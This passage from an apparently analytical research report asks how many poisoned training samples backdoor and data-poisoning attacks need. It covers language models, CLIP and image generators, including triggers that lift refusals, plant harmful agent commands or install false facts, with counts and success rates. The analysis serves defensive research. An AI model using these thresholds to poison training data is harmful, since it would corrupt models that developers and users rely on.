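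Souly and colleagues warn against treating either equation as a law, because many functions look alike within the range they tested and small changes to the data or to the permitted operations lead to different equations. They also asked the program for the simplest equation that contained success rate, poison count and dataset size, so the presence of *N* is weak evidence of a real dependence. The equation for Pythia has no *N*. The fits support the claim that a hundredfold increase in clean data changed the required number of poisoned samples very little, but they don't show what happens in a dataset a million times larger.

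The UK AI Security Institute's short announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, describes the required number of poisoned samples as not increasing with model or dataset size, rather than as "near-constant". That is a fair description of the gibberish backdoor in the tested range, but the fine-tuning equations allow for a slow increase.

Two later fine-tuning studies reached opposite conclusions. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisons, even when poisons made up almost half the data, but backdoors often worked with about 1,000 or more. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found instead that success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, with 2,000 poisons in 5,000 samples working as well as 4,000 in 10,000.

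The results probably differ because the studies examined different kinds of behaviour. *SilentCall* concerns a backdoor with a trigger, while the *Phantom Transfer* comparison concerns a general preference that the model shows without one. Clean answers to ordinary questions may counteract such a preference, but they contain nothing that would counteract the response to a trigger. In the earlier calculation, *δ* would therefore be larger for the preference. Neither study tested this explanation.

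### Growing the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate

In a test like the COCO experiment, the dataset grows at a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisons grows with it. Under the count view, attack success should therefore rise, then level off once there are more than enough poisons.

Yao and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with their attacks on CLIP, using samples of both Conceptual Captions and YFCC. The attacks' success rose quickly once there were enough poisons, then levelled off. They regard this as support for Carlini and Terzis's idea that the number of poisons drives the attack's success.

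Their other results show where saturation sets in for a dataset of a million pairs. For single images, more than 35 poisoned captions per image brought no further gain on either dataset. For backdoors with a trigger in the text, 50 to 75 poisons in Conceptual Captions were enough to put an image of the destination class among the first five results in over 80% of searches. In the YFCC sample, reaching that level took 75 poisons with a single-word trigger and 250 with a whole-sentence trigger. The threshold count can therefore differ between datasets of the same size. Yao and colleagues attribute the higher numbers in YFCC to its noisier captions.

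The rise contrasts with the flat result Yang and colleagues got on COCO with their boat-to-dog attack. Saturation probably does not explain the difference, because the COCO attack still had room to improve.

The state of the model is a better explanation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model that could already recognise boats and dogs. Yao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and even with a million clean pairs it classified only 33% of test images correctly on Conceptual Captions and 11% on YFCC. With less data, such a model would be even worse, so the attacker would be moving an image towards a class the model could barely recognise. Some of the rise in attack success may therefore come from better models rather than the larger number of poisons. The same problem affected the clean-label backdoor that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

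The attacks also had different aims. Yao and colleagues targeted single images and inputs with a trigger, which clean samples rarely contradict. The COCO attack had to override the clean photographs of boats, whose number grew along with the number of poisons. If those photographs are the main thing that counteracts the attack, one would expect a flat result even if unrelated data has little effect. Both results could then be correct for the attacks they tested. Adding unrelated pairs while keeping the number of poisons fixed would be a cleaner test on CLIP than either experiment.

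### Harder behaviours and realistic later training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. In their simplified version of such training, the switch to German largely disappeared. Anthropic adds that the pattern might not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant than gibberish.

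These gaps matter because producing gibberish is unusually easy to learn. The model only needs to recognise one phrase and then produce text with no structure, without having to choose the right action in a new situation. 250 examples may therefore be enough for reasons that have little to do with more useful attacks.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing a small share of poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. This later training had three stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when its input contained the trigger. They counted the attack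 as successful on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs, across all three model sizes. The earlier figure therefore doesn't apply to this behaviour. Hu and colleagues can't tell whether the more complex behaviour or the later training explains this, because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't yet use the format in which the agent gives commands.

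A much larger dose did survive. When poisons made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. Counting each attempt separately, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. At the document length used in the smaller runs, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the number that was enough to produce gibberish.

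Model size again made a large difference. With the ordinary-looking trigger, attack success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same number and share of poisons, so neither the number of poisons nor any measure of their share can explain the increase on its own.

The count view is compatible with a higher threshold for harder behaviours, provided that the threshold does not change as the dataset grows. In some of their runs, Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents with each of the three models and trained the larger models on more text. With the rare string as the trigger, the success rate after all the later training was 0.6% for the smallest model (15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). Success therefore rose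 and then fell with model and dataset size, although the number of poisoned documents was constant and their share of the data fell steadily.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied widely. At the 0.1% share, three runs of the largest model with the same trigger gave success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%. Cutting the number of documents for that model from 50,000 to 2,500 raised the measured rate from 0.8% to 1.4%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. Testing whether a fixed number of poisons is also enough for this kind of backdoor would require several runs at each dataset size, with the model's size held constant.

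## The view that clean data on the attacked concept decides

This view holds that poisons must outweigh the clean samples about dogs and closely related things to change what a model associates with a word like "dog", and that pictures of bridges or kitchens hardly matter.

The accounting of losses behind the dilution argument can support this view too. Compare a normal model with one that draws cats for the word "dog". Let *G* be the average amount by which the second model's loss on a poison is lower than the first's. Let *L* be the average amount by which its loss on a clean sample about dogs is higher, and *U* the same for a clean sample about anything else. The second model fits the whole training set better if

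*p* × *G* > *m* × *L* + (*N* − *m*) × *U*.

If the change doesn't affect unrelated samples, *U* is zero and the condition becomes *p/m* > *L/G*, so the amount of unrelated data doesn't matter. The class-share view amounts to the claim that *U* is practically zero, which is plausible for a large network that can change its response to one word without changing its other responses. *U* is exactly zero in the regression problem that Halder and colleagues analysed.

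The claim holds only if *U* is very small, though. If a concept makes up 0.1% of the dataset, there are 999 unrelated samples for every related one, so a *U* of a thousandth of *L* would give the unrelated data about as much weight as the related data. The condition also determines only which model fits the data better, and training may not find that model. An attack may therefore need a minimum number of poisons as well as a minimum class share.

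### How rare single concepts are

Shan and colleagues first measured concept sparsity by word frequency, the fraction of samples whose caption contains a given noun. For most nouns in LAION-Aesthetic, that fraction is below 0.04%, or 240,000 images. Ten words common in prompts for the image generator Midjourney averaged only 0.07%.

The word frequency of "dog" leaves out pictures captioned "puppy" or "husky", although these also teach a model what dogs look like. Semantic frequency includes them. To calculate it, Shan and colleagues turned each concept into an embedding with CLIP's text network and treated two concepts as related if their embeddings were less than 4.8 apart, a cut-off they chose by measuring distances between synonyms. They then added up the samples for each concept and all those related to it. Even by this broader count, more than 92% of concepts each accounted for less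 than 0.2% of the samples, and the most common concept accounted for 4.17%.

The two measures can rank concepts very differently:

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency |
|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

"Fantasy" appears in more captions than "neon", but "neon" has about twenty times as much related data. If related data competes with the poisons, "neon" should be harder to attack.

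Poisoning one concept also damages related ones, which suggests that clean data on related concepts competes with the poisons. When Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an already trained model, with 100 optimised samples, 85% of the images for that concept came out wrong. The rate was 76% for other concepts less than 3 away, 69% at distances of 3 to 6, 22% at 6 to 9, and 5% beyond that, which is no worse than an unpoisoned model. If poisoned pictures of dogs affect "puppy", clean pictures of puppies presumably help protect "dog". The effect fades gradually with distance, so a fixed cut-off at 4.8 probably leaves out some data that competes with the poisons.

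### Overriding concepts in models trained from scratch

Shan and colleagues tested the view by training text-to-image models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and attacking 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). Each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean samples. The simplest poisons were mislabelled images, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog.

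With 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, it succeeded 92% and 98% of the time. The poisons equaled only 22% and 44% of the amount of related clean data, so they didn't need to outnumber it. But the clean data was the same in both cases, so the improvement from 500 to 1,000 poisons is consistent with all three views.

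The results also show that a poison can affect the model more than a clean sample does. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would draw a cat for "dog" *p*/(*p* + *m*) of the time, the share of dog captions that came with cats. That gives 18% for 500 poisons and 31% for 1,000. To explain the classifier's figures of 77% and 92%, each poison would have to count for roughly 15 to 26 clean samples. The true ratio is probably lower, because the classifier also counts ruined pictures as successes and many of the 2,260 related samples don't contain the attacked word. Shan and colleagues point out that ordinary captioned images vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out.

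Comparing concepts gives better evidence about which measure to use. Shan and colleagues attacked 15 objects of differing frequency in models trained from scratch and found that rarer concepts were easier to attack. But the count view and the whole-set view both predict equal success for every concept when the number of poisons and the size of the dataset are fixed. Success correlated only weakly with word frequency but strongly with semantic frequency, as one would expect if pictures of puppies help to defend "dog". With only 15 concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Common and rare objects may also differ in other ways, such as how varied they look.

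Shan and colleagues avoided that problem by varying the amount of clean data for a given concept. They added related samples from LAION-5B to the training set and counted how many poisons the attack then needed for a 90% success rate. These were optimised poisons, which are stronger than mislabelled images. The number needed rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged 2% of it, though they don't state how many concepts this average covers. The result is still hard to reconcile with the other two views. Doubling the related data for an average concept enlarges a million-pair dataset by only about 0.2%, so the whole-set view predicts almost no change in the number of poisons needed, and the count view predicts none.

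A linear relation isn't necessarily a proportional one, however. The number of poisons needed could follow

*p* = *a* + *b* × *m*,

where *a* is a minimum that applies even without competing data. Only if *a* is zero does the class share alone decide. There is some sign that it isn't. For a concept with 2,260 related samples, 2% would be 45 poisons, but across the four models that Shan and colleagues attacked, 50 optimised poisons succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time. The 2% figure also fails for models that had already learned a concept from far more data, which needed a much smaller proportion.

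### Attacks on subgroups

Earlier research on ordinary classifiers used a similar measure. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants errors on one subgroup of the data, such as faces of people of a certain age and ethnicity, without using a trigger. The budget is a multiple of *m*, which here is the number of clean samples in the subgroup. In the simplest version, the attacker adds samples that resemble the subgroup but have a wrong label.

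The table shows how much the error rate rose, in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit subgroups in each test. The large networks were pre-trained models that the researchers fine-tuned.

| Task and model | Average subgroup size | *p/m* = 50% | *p/m* = 100% | *p/m* = 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small network | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images, large network | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
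| Faces, large network | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Income data, small network | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Film reviews, large network | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

With as many poisons as clean samples, the rise ranged from 13 to 62 points, so the same class share can have very different effects on different tasks and models. The typical subgroup was harmed less than these five. Damage outside the attacked subgroup was small, about 1.4 points for both CIFAR-10 and the income data when *p/m* was 100%, so an attack can leave performance on other data largely intact.

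Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues better separates the effect of the class share from that of the poison count. They had sorted the data into 100 clusters of similar samples to find the subgroups, and they also tried 50, 200 and 400. With 400 clusters, the average subgroup is one-eighth the size it is with 50, so a fixed *p/m* gives one-eighth as many poisons. They found little significant difference in the results. If only the number of poisons mattered, the attacks should have done much more damage to the larger subgroups. But the samples in smaller clusters are more alike, which may make those clusters easier to attack and hide the effect of having fewer poisons.

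Jagielski and colleagues also prove a theorem about learners that decide on each subgroup from that subgroup's data alone, which is like assuming that *U* is zero. With *k* subgroups in a dataset of *N* samples, some attack with at most *N/k* poisons has a better than even chance of changing what such a learner learns. If the smallest subgroup makes up a fraction *f* of the population, an attack with fewer than 2*fN* poisons works with probability at least 1 − e^(−*fN*/2). The expected number of clean samples in that subgroup is *fN*, so the attacker needs at most about twice that many poisons.

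The theorem shows how many poisons are enough but doesn't rule out success with fewer, and real models only partly meet its assumption. Even with twice as many poisons as clean samples, no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, the attack harmed the large network more than the small one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models learn more specific rules for each subgroup.

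A subgroup's resistance to poisoning depends on more than its size. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) trained linear classifiers on synthetic data and on the same income dataset, and looked for the smallest set of poisons that made a model misclassify at least half of a subgroup. In the synthetic data, all subgroups were similarly easy to attack when the classes overlapped, but some were much harder to attack than others when the classes were well separated.

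The increase in loss on the clean data from a normal model to one that misclassified the subgroup was a good predictor on both kinds of data. In the terms used above, that increase is (*m* × *L* + (*N* − *m*) × *U*) / *N*. The number of clean samples therefore matters, but so does *L*, the added loss from misclassifying each one. A few samples that the normal model classifies confidently may make an attack harder than many borderline ones would.

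### Competition from the destination concept

In contrastive models, the clean data that counteracts an attack may concern the destination rather than the attacked concept. Yang and colleagues tested attacks between every pair of the 20 labelled classes in the dataset they had used for the sheep attack. The highest-ranked destination image usually came around tenth or better, but attacks with "person" as the destination did noticeably worse. The training set had 25 labelled photographs for every class, so the number of labelled photographs doesn't explain the difference.

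Yang and colleagues looked through the photographs and found many people in pictures labelled as other classes. One picture labelled as a chair shows several people sitting together, and one labelled as a television monitor shows a man with a laptop. The captions sometimes mention only the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that the dataset contained more clean pictures of people than its labels indicated, which effectively lowered the poisoning rate.

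A correctly captioned picture of a person doesn't directly affect what a text-to-image model learns about the word "sheep", but it does affect what CLIP learns. Whenever the picture is in the same batch as a clean caption about sheep, training moves the two apart, while the attacker wants them closer together. For contrastive models, *m* may therefore have to include clean data on both concepts.

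Yang and colleagues didn't test their explanation by removing the extra people, and the scoring may partly explain the result. MinRank counts only images labelled "person". If a poisoned model responded to a caption about sheep with pictures of people, those labelled "chair" or "television monitor" could rank highest and make the attack look weaker than it was. If the class-share view were right, "person" should also have been hard to attack, because it had so much clean data, but Yang and colleagues mention no such difficulty.

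### Unrelated data and rare phrases

Shan and colleagues varied the related data, but didn't test whether unrelated data matters as little as the view implies. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed, which suggests that unrelated data does matter that little, at least for backdoors.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a more complicated pattern in language models fine-tuned to answer "Michael" in German but not the control prompts. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the open model Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German at most 4% of the time, so the attack required some clean data. Too much clean data weakened it, however. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones lowered the success rate once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. None of the three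 measures accounts for clean data that first helps an attack and then hinders it.

In the opposite case, the attacked phrase appears in almost no clean data. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, inserted brand logos into training images so that a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL would add the logos to its pictures unprompted. When the captions contained no hint of the logo, poisoning 25% of the images put it in 10.5% of the model's pictures, and poisoning all of them put it in 45%. When Jang and colleagues added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images only, poisoning 5% of the images was enough for a success rate of 45.5%.

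Users often include such phrases in their prompts, but few training captions contain them. Jang and colleagues build on the idea of concept sparsity and argue that clean images therefore interfere less with the link between the phrase and the logo. The twentyfold reduction supports the view that competing data is the main obstacle.

But the same experiment shows that the class share can't be the only thing that matters. When only poisoned captions contain the phrase, *m* is zero and the class share is infinite at any dose, yet success rose from 6.5% with 1% poisoned images to 65% with 25%. In the subset of 3,000 images that Jang and colleagues used, 1% is about 30 images, apparently too few even without competing clean images. This fits a rule like *p* = *a* + *b* × *m*, where *a* is the minimum number of poisoned images the attacker needs even when *m* is zero.

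### Overriding facts in language models

Facts could be used to test this view in language models, since the training text repeats some of them far more often than others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 statements per country, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in at least 95.8% of direct tests. With 500, two small models still rated the true capital as more likely in 15 of 33 cases.

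The class-share view could explain why 500 false statements overrode some facts and not others, if the facts that were not overridden were more common in the models' original training text. But Tian and Rizoiu varied the number of false statements, not how common the facts were. A direct test would use the same number of false statements about famous and obscure capitals and compare the results.

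Even 1,000 false statements didn't replace a fact in every kind of question. Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among a group of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, depending on the model. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. The poisons had changed the fact the models stated directly but left intact much of the knowledge they used to answer other questions. Which clean samples belong in *m* may therefore depend on how the attacker expects people to use the model.

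## Which experiments can tell the three measures apart

An experiment can support one measure of the poisoning budget over another only if the two change by different factors between its runs. The table shows what the main experiments varied and kept fixed. For triggers, *m* is zero, assuming no clean sample contains them.

| Experiment | Varied | Kept fixed | Can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, COCO subsets | *N*, *m* and *p* by the same factor | *p/N* and *p/m* | the count from the two shares |
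| Schwarzschild and colleagues, 1% of CIFAR-10 | *N*, *m* and *p* by the same factor | *p/N* and *p/m* | the count from the two shares |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, same number of poisons in more data | *N* and *m* together | *p* | the count from the two shares |
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP backdoor | *N* | *p*; *m* is zero | the count from the whole-set share |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | *N* and *p* separately | *m* is zero | the count from the whole-set share |
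| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | harmless data; *p* and refusals together | *p/m*, if *m* counts the refusals | all three, if *m* counts the refusals |
| Shan and colleagues, 15 objects | *m* | *p* and *N* | the class share from the other two |
| Shan and colleagues, added related data | *m* | *N*, almost | the class share from the other two |
| Jagielski and colleagues, cluster sizes | *m* and *p* by the same factor | *p/m*, and *N* almost | the class share from the other two |

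None of these experiments varied related and unrelated clean data separately for the same attack on the same model. Shan and colleagues added related data when they attacked concepts in an image generator, while Souly and colleagues added unrelated data when they planted a trigger in a language model. The disagreement over whether to use the class share or the count therefore comes partly from comparing different attacks.

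A better test would train the same model separately on four datasets containing the same poisons: a baseline, one with ten times the related data, one with ten times the unrelated data, and one with both. The count view predicts equal success on all four. The class-share view predicts that only adding related data weakens the attack. The whole-set view predicts that adding unrelated data accounts for nearly all of the weakening, because unrelated data makes up nearly all of the dataset when the concept is rare.

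### The COCO subsets

The COCO subsets kept both shares fixed because Yang and colleagues shrank every class by the same factor. After they dropped the two smallest classes and set aside 50 test photographs from each of the others, the full training set had roughly 1,500 photographs per class, so its 284 poisons equalled 19% of an average class. The medium and small sets had proportionally fewer photographs per class and fewer poisons, so their poisons also equalled 19% of an average class.

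The paper doesn't give the number of boat photographs, and a count based on its labels would be too low. When a photograph showed several kinds of object, the researchers picked one at random as its label, so some pictures of boats are labeled as something else. But random sampling reduces the number of those pictures in the same proportion, so the true share of boat photographs stayed about the same in all three sets.

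### What grew in the fine-tuning sets

In their Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues mixed three kinds of data: harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They always used as many refusals as poisons. With 100 poisons, a set of 1,000 samples therefore had 100 refusals and 800 harmless samples, and a set of 100,000 had 100 refusals and 99,800 harmless samples.

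If the refusals are the related data, only unrelated data grew. The whole-set share fell from 10% to 0.1%, while the class share stayed at 100%. The attack worked about equally well, which is strong evidence against the whole-set share but is also what the class-share view predicts. The experiment therefore can't show that related clean data doesn't weaken an attack. Testing that would take a run with 100 poisons and, say, 10,000 refusals.

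The design shows that class share isn't the only thing that matters, at least if *m* counts the refusals. Every poisoned dataset had a class share of 100%, but attacks failed with few poisons and succeeded with more, so success must also require some minimum number of poisons.

In the GPT-3.5 experiment on switching to German, by contrast, all the clean data consisted of English questions with English answers. The researchers made each poison by altering one of these pairs, so poisons replaced clean samples. If every English answer counts as related data, *m* grew from about 900 in the smallest dataset to about 99,900 in the largest, yet 50 to 90 poisons were enough in both. Clean examples of the normal behaviour without the trigger therefore hardly raised the number of poisons needed. This suggests that the Llama refusals, which also lacked the trigger, may not have raised it much either.

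### How many clean sheep there were

The 25 labelled photographs of sheep in the attack by Yang and colleagues came from PASCAL, a set of 1,000 photographs with 50 in each of 20 classes. Half of the photographs in PASCAL were used for training. The other 31,873 training photographs came from Flickr30k, which has no class labels, so nobody counted the sheep among them.

It is also unclear whether the poisons were added to the clean data or replaced some of it. Yang and colleagues define the training set as the clean data plus the poisons. But they explain the difficulty of "person" as a destination by writing that "more person images would remain" at the same poisoning rate, which sounds like replacement. The poisons reused captions from the attacked class, and 25 poisons with five captions each would use all 125 captions of the labelled sheep. If the poisons were replacements, the training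 set may have had no correctly captioned sheep from PASCAL.

The whole-set share rounds to 0.08% whether the poisons were additions or replacements, but the class share differs greatly. Suppose one in a thousand Flickr photographs showed a sheep, about as often as "dog" appears in LAION-Aesthetic's captions. That would add 32 clean samples. The class share would then be 44% with additions and 78% with replacements, both far above the 2% that Shan and colleagues found for optimised poisons.

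Another test by Yang and colleagues shows that the labels reveal little. They poisoned one model with two attacks at once, one linking sheep to aeroplanes and the other linking sofas to birds, at a combined rate of 0.16%. Sheep and sofas each had 25 labelled training photographs, so the two attacks were equal on all three measures if the poisons were evenly split. Yet an aeroplane appeared in the first ten results for 98% of sheep searches, while a bird appeared in the first ten for only 55% of sofa searches. The Flickr photographs may have contained more sofas than sheep, or sofas and birds may have been harder to link for some other reason.

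A low poisoning rate can coincide with a high class share in ordinary classifiers too. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier of vehicle sounds that added a trigger to truck recordings and relabelled them as cars. The attack altered 0.5% of the training set, but the set had only about 182 truck recordings, so 26% of them were poisoned. That is about 47 poisons against 135 clean recordings, a class share of 35%. The model then classified 94.87% of truck recordings as cars, whether or not they contained the trigger. The backdoor had become an override of the whole class, while accuracy over all classes was still 87.44%.

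*RPP* (2026) reports backdoor success above 95% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% in datasets with extreme class imbalance. Such rates can't be compared with those from balanced datasets unless the papers also give class sizes.

### Whether clean data contradict the poison

The main point of dispute is how much of the clean data contradicts what the poisons teach. A mathematical argument in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) helps to make this precise. Take a small region of possible inputs that contains *q* poisons and *c* clean samples, none of which belongs to the destination class. A classifier that matched its training data exactly would predict the destination class in that region with probability

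*q* / (*q* + *c*).

The formula doesn't include the size of the rest of the dataset. Poisons dominate most easily where clean samples are sparse, and the paper's attack is designed to exploit this. For a common concept, *c* is large and grows as the developer collects more data. For a new trigger, *c* is zero, and the formula gives a probability of 1 after a single poison. Real models need more than one because they must first learn to recognise the trigger, which the formula leaves out.

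In a later stage of the German experiment, Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models they had poisoned with 90 or 180 samples and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, which directly oppose the habit of answering in German. About 100 of these samples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. By contrast, adding tens of thousands of ordinary English samples to the original dataset had hardly changed the number of poisons needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the German questions came after the poisons while the English samples were mixed in with them, and clean data that arrives later can weaken a backdoor even when it is unrelated to it.

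False facts are a natural case of contradicted content, and they seem to need more poisons than simple triggers do. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents that assert a false fact. The models typically began to treat the fact as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed only 250. Using more documents helped with facts that more blatantly contradicted the models' existing knowledge.

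*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty at lower doses. After training on one document for each of 40 false facts, Qwen3-8B believed 8% of the facts. It believed 28% with 100 documents per fact and 32% with 500, so a fivefold increase in documents added only four percentage points.

These comparisons are weak evidence at best. The false-fact studies trained finished models further and measured belief, while the gibberish experiments trained models from scratch that only had to produce noise. Neither set of experiments varied the amount of text that stated the true fact. A blatant falsehood probably contradicts more of the original training data than a subtle one, but it may also be harder to learn for other reasons.

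A model can also repeat one part of a false claim without repeating another. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson in the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models still generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson even when they no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests. Whether that attack counts as a success therefore depends on which part of the claim is measured. The relevant clean data may also differ between parts, so *m* might need to be counted separately for each.

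Tian and Rizoiu also point out that most poisoning studies use a trigger. The evidence for a constant count therefore comes mainly from attacks that clean data hardly contradicts, and extending it to common concepts or well-known facts would be risky.

### An illustrative model

The linear rule from the previous section can bring the three views together. The version here is this report's own illustration, and no published study has established it. Let *k* be the number of poisons an attack needs when nothing contradicts it, and *a* the number of extra poisons needed for each clean sample on the attacked concept. Then

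poisons needed = *k* + *a* × *m*.

This example uses *k* = 50 and *a* = 0.02. Shan and colleagues measured the 2% with an image generator, and 50 is a round number close to the lowest count that worked in the German experiment. Figures from such different models may not belong in one equation, so the results show only how the rule behaves.

An average concept in the dataset used by Shan and colleagues had 2,260 related clean samples in a million, so the rule gives 50 + 45, or about 95 poisons. In a dataset of 100 million with the same proportions, *m* is 226,000 and the attacker needs about 4,570 poisons. A new trigger needs 50 poisons in either dataset. The next table shows the same concept at five dataset sizes.

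| *N* | *m* | Poisons needed | *p/N* | *p/m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 50 | 0.5% | 220% |
| 100,000 | 226 | 55 | 0.055% | 24% |
| 1 million | 2,260 | 95 | 0.0095% | 4.2% |
| 10 million | 22,600 | 502 | 0.0050% | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 226,000 | 4,570 | 0.0046% | 2.0% |

Each view is a special case:

- **Count.** If *m* is far below *k/a*, here 2,500, the attacker needs about *k* poisons. This covers new triggers at any dataset size and ordinary concepts in small datasets.
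- **Class share.** If *m* is far above 2,500, *k* hardly matters and the attacker needs a class share of about *a*.
- **Whole-set share.** If *m* is large and the concept's frequency *f* also stays fixed as the dataset grows, the attacker needs a whole-set share of about *a* × *f*. That share is constant for one concept but differs between concepts.

Two careful researchers could therefore draw different conclusions about the same attack, depending on the dataset sizes they tested. Enlarging the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 samples would raise the number of poisons needed by less than a tenth, which would suggest that only the count matters. Going from 10 million to 100 million would raise it ninefold, which would suggest that the share matters. If all the growth came from unrelated data, *m* would stay at 2,260 and 95 poisons would be enough at every dataset size.

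### Results the model fails to fit

Several results in the literature don't fit the rule, at least with a single pair of values for *k* and *a*:

- **Models that already know the concept.** Shan and colleagues estimate that their pretrained image generators had seen an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept. The rule then demands almost 20,000 optimised poisons, but about 100 were enough. It does better if *m* counts only the clean data that accompanies the poisons. The researchers updated these models on 100,000 new samples, which at the same frequency would include about 160 related ones, and the rule then gives 53.
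- **The weakening CLIP backdoor.** For a new trigger patch, the rule gives the same number at every dataset size. But Carlini and Terzis found that 75 poisons worked well in a million pairs and less well in 2 or 3 million. Unrelated data may have a small effect of its own. One extra poison for every 60,000 unrelated samples would be enough to explain the result, and in a dataset of 400 million pairs, the size of CLIP's, it would add more than 6,000.
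- **Very different minimums.** Three poisons sometimes redirected a single image in CLIP, while 250 documents failed to plant a harmful command in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Neither attack faced much direct contradiction, so *k* must depend heavily on the behaviour and the model.
- **Small subgroups.** Jagielski and colleagues raised the error rate on some groups of faces by an average of 38.5 percentage points with about 38 poisons per group, fewer than the supposed minimum of 50. They also found little difference between large and small clusters at the same class share, whereas a fixed minimum should protect the small ones.
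- **Convex polytope.** When Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 at different sizes, the smallest set had 5 poisons where the rule demands 51, and the largest had 500 where it demands 150. The attack should have failed on the smallest set and succeeded on the largest. Its success rate instead fell from 100% to 26%.
- **Clean data that helps.** In *Homeopathic Learning*, the backdoor hardly worked without any clean data. The rule treats clean data only as an obstacle.

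The rule also ignores the learning rate, the order of the samples, and clean data on the destination concept, which seems to matter in contrastive models. It gives a single threshold, whereas success rates usually rise gradually with the number of poisons. It is best used to understand why experiments disagree, and would be a poor tool for predicting the outcome of a new one.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

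The Lethal Dose Conjecture holds that no defence can tolerate more than about *N/n* poisons, where *N* is the size of the training set. This appears to support the whole-set share and to conflict with a near-constant count. In the formal version by Wang and colleagues, *n* is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner can predict the label of a single test input with a chosen reliability. An attacker who inserts and removes about *N/n* samples on average can then reduce any learner's prediction to chance or worse. If the target takes 1,000 samples to learn, the limit is about 1,000 poisons in a million samples, or 100,000 in 100 million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture leaves out constant factors.

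The general argument compares two possible worlds in which the input has different correct labels. If the data in the two worlds differ in only a fraction *δ* of samples, a learner needs at least about 1/*δ* clean samples to tell which world it is in. But an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about *δN* of the *N* samples. If *δ* is one in a thousand, learning takes at least about a thousand samples, and attacking a set of a million takes about a thousand changes. Wang and colleagues prove both halves of this argument, but it remains unproved that every learning problem has a pair of worlds for which the two limits match.

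They prove the full conjecture for the problem with equally common classes described earlier and for two others:

- **Pure memorisation.** The label of one input reveals nothing about any other. With *C* equally common inputs, learning one label takes a number of samples proportional to *C*, and an attack takes about *N/C*.
- **Overlapping classes.** The samples of each of *C* classes scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped cloud. Learning takes about *C*/Δ samples and an attack takes about Δ × *N/C*. The quantity Δ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the test input is almost as close to the second-nearest centre as to the nearest.

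These two results are also consistent with the class-share view, because *N/C* is the number of clean samples per input or class. In the problem with overlapping classes, Δ plays the same role as *a* in the illustrative model. Inputs near a class boundary have a smaller Δ and need fewer poisons.

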